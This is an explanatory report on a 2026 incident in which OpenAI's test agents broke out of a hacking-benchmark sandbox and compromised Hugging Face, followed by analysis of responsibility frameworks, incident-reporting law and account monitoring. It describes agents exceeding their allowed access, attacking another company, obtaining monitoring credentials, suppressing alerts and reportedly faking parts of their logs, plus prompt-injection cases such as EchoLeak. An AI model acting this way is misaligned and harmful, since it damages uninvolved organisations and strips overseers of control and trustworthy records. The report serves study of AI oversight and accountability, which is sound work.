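- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
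- 19 July: Agents broke further into OpenAI's research systems and set off an alert. Staff began stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR published their reports.

OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and when. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read over a thousand transcripts, largely with the help of AI, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit.

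### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also got administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and took passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from a single server to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

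The agents downloaded four private code repositories and opened a draft pull request in Hugging Face's code, as Hacktron did at OpenAI twelve days later. Nobody merged the agents' request. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face as saying the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

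At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of part of the cloud systems used for research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the research systems to the internet. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

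Most of the agent's 17,600 recorded actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. This fits OpenAI's view that the models were pursuing a test score and did not intend harm. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials.

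### Why OpenAI found out so late

OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have learned of its part from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

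The monitoring tool had worked on 27 June, so a lack of alerts doesn't explain the delay. People looked at the right activity, identified the test causing it and let it run. After the July outage, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the managers responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion sooner, within days, while the intruder's identity was still unknown. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend attack had exposed a gap there too.

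### The correction about Modal

Modal rents out computing power on which customers run their own programs. In a technical timeline published on 27 July, Hugging Face named Modal as the outside infrastructure from which the agents had launched their attack. News reports soon described Modal as another company the agents had got into.

Two days later Hugging Face updated its post to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". A Modal customer had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. Modal says that the agents' commands stayed inside that customer's container and affected no other customer, and OpenAI, which had the agents' records, agrees.

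On 30 July, Hugging Face made another correction. The application carried the name of CyberGym, a security benchmark, which made it look as if the benchmark's developers were involved. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set up the application, with an open entry point that the original CyberGym software doesn't have.

These corrections change who needs to act. One Modal customer needed to put a login on one application. If the agents had broken through the isolation between Modal's customers, Modal would have needed a patch, and every customer would have had reason to worry about their data. Reporting that "the agents hacked Modal" would have warned thousands of people unnecessarily and might not have alerted the customer who needed to add the login.

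OpenAI similarly distinguishes the Hugging Face break-in, which it classes as a platform-level compromise, from the models' access to four accounts on four other services. It says the models got into those accounts during the same incident by using publicly exposed credentials. It found no evidence of wider damage to those services.

### Why suspending accounts couldn't help

OpenAI's staff had started the test and the company's own computers were running the agents, so there was no customer account to monitor or suspend. The filters that might have detected a customer doing the same thing were off.

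The agents had found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. As with stolen API keys, it made sense for Hugging Face to cancel the credentials but not to ban their owners, who were not behind the break-in. Modal could have shut down the open application, though the agents would probably have looked for another.

The one effect of the safeguards on commercial accounts was to hinder Hugging Face's own investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Earlier admission might have prevented the problem.

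Withdrawing the models was the closest OpenAI could come to a ban. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and found another version still running on 29 July. A provider has much more control over its own models than over a determined customer, but it still has to know where they are running to withdraw them.

Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. The victims of GTG-1002 had a similar problem with the hidden accounts Claude had created.

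This left isolation and internal monitoring as the safeguards, and OpenAI is changing both. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly, and puts two independent layers of network controls around them. It has also expanded the automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than additional monitoring would.

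OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the current system knowing what had happened. Monitoring also works only if the agents can't interfere with it, and in July the test agents had obtained credentials for part of it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

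### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew in other agents. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

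OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence that the break-in was foreseeable. By 5 July, the company knew that agents had taken over the service between them and the internet. It restarted the tests two days later with that service still in place. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, in unrelated training work, although OpenAI doesn't make clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

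OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents escaped through one that nobody knew about. But the company could have expected another attempt without predicting the exact flaw. It was harder to predict that the agents would go on to attack another company, and this is probably OpenAI's strongest defence.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This supports its assurance that customers were using something safer, but it also means that OpenAI had effective protections and ran the test without them. OpenAI had to leave off the filters that block hacking, since they would have blocked the test itself. It is less obvious why it couldn't have had a second model check for actions outside the sandbox, as it already does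 in Codex.

The state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety. It alleges that the company had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. The deception claim doesn't depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the July attack.

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its unfair competition law and public nuisance rules. It wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of related profits, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders could well affect OpenAI more than the money.

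OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models hacked real systems during testing. His complaint about California's choice of defendant is fair, but it barely addresses whether OpenAI should have stopped its own tests in June.

### The European inquiry and the research exemption

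The European Commission's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in October and said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

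The Commission is preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and as of 6 December it had not announced an investigation. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, a far larger threat to OpenAI than California's penalty per violation.

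Some legal experts doubt that the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A research exemption makes sense if the risks stay in the laboratory, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. Whether the Act applies to this case still depends on its wording. The exemption seems to fit the internal prototype, which did most of the damage, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to customers the same month.

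## Responsibility under the CoSAI framework, contracts and the law

Hugging Face had to correct its account of the July break-in to make clear that one of Modal's customers, not Modal itself, had a security gap to close. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants organisations to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Its voluntary AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, assigns each part of an AI system to a responsible party. Contracts and the law decide who pays for a failure and who has to report it, and they don't always divide the duties the same way.

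### From cloud computing to five layers

The framework adapts an arrangement from cloud computing. When companies first moved their software onto rented servers, it was unclear whether the provider or the customer was responsible for a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes how the two came to divide the work. The provider secures the hardware and the software that lets many customers share a machine, and each customer secures its own data, logins, settings and applications. Under this division, the customer was clearly responsible in the Modal case, because it had left its own application open and the isolation between customers had held.

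AI systems usually involve more companies than that. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) describes the arguments that follow a failure. The model company blames the product company's configuration, the product company blames the business that deployed the product, and the business blames changes its contractors never documented. CoSAI has therefore expanded earlier three-layer schemes for AI, including Microsoft's, to five layers:

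- **AI business and usage.** The organisation that deploys the system sets the rules for using it, trains its staff and complies with the regulations of its industry.
- **AI information.** The organisation classifies its data and decides which of it the system may read.
- **AI application.** The application developer connects the model to data and tools, and writes the code that checks what goes in and comes out.
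- **AI platform.** The platform provider runs the model and secures the machines and interfaces.
- **AI model provider.** The company that trained the model tests it and publishes its known weaknesses.

The letting agency with the email assistant would fill the first three roles, and its provider would fill the other two. A hospital might have a different supplier for each role.

CoSAI distinguishes the accountable party, which answers for the result, from responsible parties, which do the work. For identity and access management, the organisation is accountable and the platform provider is responsible. So the agency answers for who can use its account, although the provider runs the login system. Several parties can share the work, but CoSAI's principle is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity". Chuvala (2026) likewise rejects "shared" as a "valid final answer"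 in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*.

### How duties shift with the type of service

A company's duties can be very different depending on what it buys. With finished software, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the provider designs and runs the application and supplies the model. The customer still has to classify its data, configure the product and tell staff how they may use it.

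A platform service, such as Amazon Bedrock, offers models and development tools. The customer designs the application and its safety systems, so it is also responsible for flaws in their design. With an infrastructure service, the customer rents only computing power and runs a model of its choice. The customer must also supply the guardrails and monitoring, while the provider is responsible for the machines, storage and network.

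CoSAI also divides the prompt into parts and identifies who is responsible for each piece of text the model reads, which is useful for dealing with injection attacks. An "agentic provider" here is a company that supplies the software for running agents.

| Part of the prompt | Infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
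| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for planning and using tools | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This division works well for EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Microsoft is responsible under the framework because the email reached the model as a retrieved document in finished software, and only Microsoft could repair the service. But if a company had built a similar assistant on a platform, responsibility would be "shared", an answer the framework was meant to rule out.

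The entry for user input is also harsher than it looks, because the "customer" is the business that bought the service. A car dealership with a public chatbot is therefore responsible for whatever strangers type into it. That is probably right for planning, since the dealership chose to open the chatbot to the public, but it shouldn't excuse a supplier that sold the chatbot with no protection against strangers.

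CoSAI's summary matrix is less helpful than these detailed lists because it contradicts itself on infrastructure services. It marks all five layers as "customer-owned", which it defines as the customer having full accountability. But it also marks the provider's side of every layer as "provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. The appendix is more useful for finding out who secures a self-hosted model, because it assigns the model's guardrails to the customer and the hardware to the provider.

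### The chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI's main example is a customer-facing chatbot connected to a database. Someone uses a prompt injection to get past its guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. Four parties then have something to answer for:

- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection and for documenting that weakness.
- The platform provider answers for the isolation between customers, which limits how far the damage can spread.
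- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access and having a plan for incidents.

Suppose the letting agency hires a developer to build a chatbot that tells tenants when the plumber is coming. The developer connects it to the whole tenant database, including bank details, because the agency never said which fields were sensitive. A stranger then gets the chatbot to list every tenant's bank details.

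The leak required all three failures. The data would have stayed private if the model had resisted the injection or if the database connection had been limited to repair appointments. The developer would probably have limited the connection if the agency had labelled the bank details as confidential. The platform provider has nothing to fix, since the attacker never reached another customer's data.

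The rule of "exactly one accountable party" formally still holds here, because CoSAI applies it to each component and not to the incident as a whole. The model provider is accountable for the model, the developer for the connection and the agency for the classification. If all three fail, each party is responsible for repairing its own part.

Fault is hard to assign where two components cover parts of the same decision. The developer answers for "data access controls", while the agency answers for "defining which data the chatbot could access". If the agency had told the developer to exclude bank details and the developer had forgotten, it would be easy to tell who was at fault. But the agency didn't say which data to exclude, and the developer didn't ask. Each can blame the other, and they would need a written specification to settle the dispute.

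The rule also doesn't rank the repairs, although some are worth much more than others. Suppose an injection succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries a thousand times has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of succeeding at least once. If the model provider makes the model ten times more resistant, the chance falls to about 10%, which is a big improvement but still leaves every tenant's bank details at risk. If the developer limits the connection to repair appointments, the attacker can succeed every time and get no bank details at all. An agency with a limited budget should therefore have the connection repaired first, even if it thinks the model was more to blame.

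CoSAI comes closest to abandoning its rule of one accountable party when it deals with autonomous agents. Its framework grades agents from level 0, which only provides information, to level 5, which makes decisions across several domains and whose actions people review only afterwards. At the lowest levels, the user or organisation is accountable because a person starts every action. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or watches the agent work, the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer". CoSAI may have had little choice, since it can be hard to trace an agent's mistake to either company's code. But these agents can do the most harm without anyone watching, and an organisation would most want one accountable party for them.

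CoSAI is more specific about stopping an agent. In its example plan, a senior operator responds to a policy breach in about a minute by pausing the agent for review, and an incident commander responds to a safety violation in about ten seconds by halting it. OpenAI's rule since the Hugging Face break-in allows 30 minutes. Ten seconds seems ambitious for a person, who would have to read the alert first. Still, naming who had the authority to stop an agent would have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

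### Why vendors call prompt injection out of scope

Some vendors don't accept the responsibilities that CoSAI assigns them. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes how researchers at one security company reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or corrupt the stored memories of AI systems. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws weren't their problem. They accepted responsibility for the security of the model but treated prompt injections, browser weaknesses and user error as outside their security programmes, sometimes classing them as social engineering.

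The complaint names no vendors and comes from a company whose business is finding such flaws. It is also too broad a description of the industry, since Microsoft accepted EchoLeak as a critical vulnerability and fixed it, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of misuse that don't involve a conventional security flaw.

The article concedes that the vendors' position "may be technically defensible". One argument for it is that responsibility should rest with whoever can control the risk. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, argues that what a company can do about a risk depends on whether it develops, integrates or deploys the AI. It says that blurring these roles could burden one party unfairly or let another escape responsibility. A model provider can't see that a letting agency has connected its chatbot to bank details, and can't remove the connection.

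Another argument starts from the NCSC's view that prompt injection will probably never have a complete fix. If that is right, a vendor couldn't keep a promise to treat every successful injection as a defect, because security programmes normally expect to close a report once engineers have corrected the code. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* adds that one injection can involve the model's design, the application's logic and its input checks, so it may be unclear who should receive a report.

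These arguments support dividing the work, but not assigning all of it to someone else. The vendor of an AI browser controls both the model's instructions and what the browser lets the model do, so under CoSAI's scheme the vendor is the application developer as well as the provider. It can limit the damage even if it can't prevent every deception. A company that sells only access to a model has a better case for referring reports to the application developer, provided it has published how often attacks on the model succeed.

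Customers can ask for the evidence CoSAI expects vendors to have before they buy. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider includes documentation of the model and its training data, adversarial test results and a list of software components. An agentic provider should also document how to override its agents. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI calls for tests of the off switch every month or after each new deployment. These documents can't show who caused a leak, but they make it harder for a vendor to claim afterwards that the customer should have known about a weakness the vendor never disclosed.

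### What contracts add

CoSAI attaches no consequences to accountability. It leaves liability and compensation to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to make sure their contracts cover both.

Contracts can lead to a very different outcome from the framework. Agreements for online services commonly make the customer responsible for its own users and for whatever happens under its credentials. They also cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the letting agency pays $300 a month on such terms, and an intruder copies its tenants' records from the provider's servers. CoSAI's framework makes the provider responsible for the breach and for repairing it, but the contract limits what the agency can recover to $3,600, which might not cover the cost of a lawyer and letters to the tenants.

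The contract and the framework agree more closely on stolen API keys, since both hold the customer responsible for access to its account. The customer would normally owe the charges unless the provider waived them. This seems fair if the customer published the key by mistake, but it is harsher if the provider could have noticed that an account that usually spent a few hundred dollars had spent thousands overnight.

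A deploying business also can't rely on its supplier's terms when its customers complain. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot gave a passenger the wrong policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay $812.02. The passenger had dealt with the airline, so it didn't matter to him which company had built the chatbot. The airline might have been able to recover the money from a supplier, but only if their contract allowed it.

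Providers usually also reserve the right to suspend an account that endangers the service or other people, sometimes without notice. CoSAI's framework has no real equivalent. Its section on the use of tools like ChatGPT and Claude makes the organisation accountable for monitoring usage and enforcing the rules, while the AI service provider only supports it. That makes sense when an employee pastes a client's records into a chatbot, but it fails when the organisation is itself the attacker. GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, had no reason to enforce a usage policy against itself.

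The CoSAI framework's largest gap for these incidents is that none of its eight kinds of party is a hostile customer, because CoSAI wrote it for organisations that buy AI and want to use it safely. The contract fills this gap by letting the provider end the relationship. Doing so can also harm an innocent customer whose key was stolen, so Microsoft's practice of emailing the customer first, described in the Storm-2139 suit, is worth having in writing.

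CoSAI schedules changes to vendor contracts for the first month of a 90-day implementation phase. A hospital group could probably negotiate a deadline for the provider to report breaches, a higher liability cap for data leaks and a warning before its account is suspended. A letting agency will usually have to accept the standard terms, so its best protection is to give the provider and the chatbot less data.

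### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers that their contracts can't remove. The strictest apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

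The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing a model's weights does not by itself cause any of these outcomes.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fill this gap by treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither document binds companies or courts, since the Code is voluntary and the guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on that reading, and it has promised "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code. LawAI finds the inclusion of breaches persuasive because reporting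 is meant to inform regulators about risks that only the AI companies can see.

The Code, in the version published in July 2025, sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| What the incident led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
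| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code therefore requires signatories to report weight theft within five days, even if the thief hasn't yet used the weights. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the Act itself requires a report only once the theft causes harm.

A leak of customers' data is a less certain case. If an attacker manipulates a model into sending out a company's files, as in EchoLeak, the model is plainly involved and a large enough leak would probably be a serious breach. If an intruder copies conversations from an ordinary database, the model may have played no part, and the Code's deadlines might not apply. The provider would still have reporting duties under the EU's general data protection law, which covers personal data however it leaks. The organisation that decides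 how the data is used normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that only processes the data for that organisation must tell it about the breach without undue delay. A breach at the letting agency's provider could therefore give the agency a deadline of its own.

Misuse by a customer can also count if the harm is serious enough. GTG-1002 used Claude to break into several organisations, so the model's involvement led to cyberattacks of the kind the Code mentions. Anthropic investigated that campaign for ten days. Under the Code's schedule, a first report would have been due about halfway through, before Anthropic knew the full extent. Helping a user with one phishing email would presumably fall well below the threshold.

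### Critical safety incidents in California

California's equivalent is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, however capable a model below that line may be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

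- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

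A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

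Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service has copied a leading model. The omission is odd because the law also makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators reduced some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

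A leak of customers' data doesn't count either, however many people it affects. Such leaks fall under ordinary breach laws, like the one under which Meta reported the Instagram hijackings to Maine. Misuse by a customer counts only on a catastrophic scale. Even then, the law might not cover an espionage campaign like GTG-1002's, because its definition requires that the AI act without human oversight, and the people who approved the break-ins arguably provided it. That requirement may suit a statute about AI going wrong, but it makes the law less useful for learning how people misuse AI.

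OpenAI's test agents were closer to what the legislature had in mind, but the law still didn't apply to them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

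The result is fairly clear for three of the four categories, since nobody stole model weights, died or lost a billion dollars. The deception category is more arguable, because Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The exception for tests doesn't obviously apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The category also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state may have thought the case didn't meet that requirement. But hundreds of agents evaded their developer's controls to attack another company, which seems at least relevant to such a risk.

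A duty to report might not have changed much in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day, while SB 53 would have given it until 4 August. The bigger missed opportunity was in May and June, when staff had already noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a "critical" incident is discovered, so it doesn't help if nobody recognises the early signs as part of one.

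OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not cover stolen weights or a leak of OpenAI's own customers' data, which a provider might be more reluctant to report.

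The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session. Two laws from that session, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system for independent audits of AI (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). But in November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) said California still needed to ensure, among other things, sufficient reporting of serious incidents.

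Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. The department has no similar duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the law failed in July. The required review is therefore narrower than Newsom's office suggests when it defends SB 53 as a law designed for updating.

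The public may also learn little from the reports the state receives. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and publishing details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. Confidentiality also prevents customers from using the system to find out whether their own provider has had an incident. Anyone can submit a report through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a victim like Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so. The state must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

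Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and applies it once a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, against California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives one definition of a critical safety incident for all three states. That definition covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so New York and Illinois appear to have copied California's omission of thefts that cause neither. KPMG also warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws.

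### Who should prevent, detect, repair and notify

When a business builds its own assistant on a provider's model, a workable division of responsibility assigns each duty to the party best placed to carry it out. This division follows CoSAI's one-party rule where possible and makes the provider responsible for dealing with hostile customers. The notification column includes warnings that victims need but no AI law requires.

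| Incident | Prevention | Detection | Repair | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform compromise | Provider secures its servers, staff accounts, stored data and weights | Provider monitors its own systems | Provider corrects the flaw and replaces exposed credentials | Provider tells affected customers and any regulator the law names; customers tell their own users where required |
| Prompt injection | Application developer limits the data and tools the model can reach; provider makes the model more resistant | Application developer logs tool calls, including failed ones | Application developer removes the excess access; provider retrains the model if needed | Business whose data leaked tells the people affected and the data protection authority where required |
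| Misuse by a customer | Provider trains refusals and filters requests | Provider looks for patterns across requests and accounts | Provider suspends the accounts; victims close the attackers' ways back in | Provider warns victims and the authorities |
| Key theft | Customer keeps keys private and sets limits; provider offers the limits | Customer checks usage against its normal work; provider flags unusual activity | Customer replaces the key and deletes any it doesn't recognise; provider cancels the key at once if the thief is attacking others | Whoever notices first tells the other; provider warns any third parties the thief attacked |

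## How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor and ban accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI use software to check traffic for hostile customers, and people examine part of what it flags. The company may then warn the user, limit or close the account or, in rare cases, go to the police. Neither company has published the whole procedure, but documents from 2025 and 2026 describe most of the steps.

### From sign-up to a ban

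In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of the company's help page on these checks. Anthropic may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine check. The user needs a camera and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't store copies or train its models on them.

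These identity checks should make it harder to return after a ban, because a new account may require another real document. But they reveal little about what someone intends to do, and a criminal can pay a stranger to sit in front of the camera. Anthropic says it may also ban an account after verification, for reasons including sign-up from an unsupported location and use by someone under 18, so a 17-year-old who completes the check may lose the account as a result.

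Classifiers check for violations during a conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular type of harm. Several can monitor the same conversation at once. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools, along with reasoning models and blocklists.

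Some misuse only becomes visible over time, as with GTG-1002's divided tasks. OpenAI has started giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI evaluated more than 4,000 of these summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, since a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

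Investigators also combine weak clues about an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. They were active mostly during mainland office hours and connected through VPNs. Many innocent people do all of these things, but OpenAI considered these clues together with the emails, concluded that the operators were probably in mainland China, and banned the accounts. Similar clues can link accounts, which matters most when a distillation campaign uses thousands of them.

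In another case, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. Much of their use was for translation and office administration, and few of those requests would have looked criminal on their own. But some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess flagged activity by reading the surrounding conversation and looking at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic lists warnings and suspensions as alternatives to a permanent ban.

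In its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, OpenAI calls this kind of action "account-level enforcement". It deals with users who keep asking, since a refusal stops only one answer. For biological misuse, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

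### Blocking one user of a business customer

When a business builds a product on a model, the model's provider may be unable to tell the product's users apart. OpenAI therefore lets businesses label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user.

Suppose a tutoring company has a chemistry assistant, and one student keeps asking it how to make a nerve agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks the student's identifier after a high-confidence violation, and all their later GPT-5 requests return an error. The other students can keep working. Without identifiers, OpenAI might have to either tolerate the student or suspend the company.

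The block is hard to correct, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The tutoring company could issue a new code to a student who was blocked by mistake, but OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. The identifiers also depend on the business being honest, since a criminal who runs the business can invent a new user for every request.

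### Why most flags can be wrong

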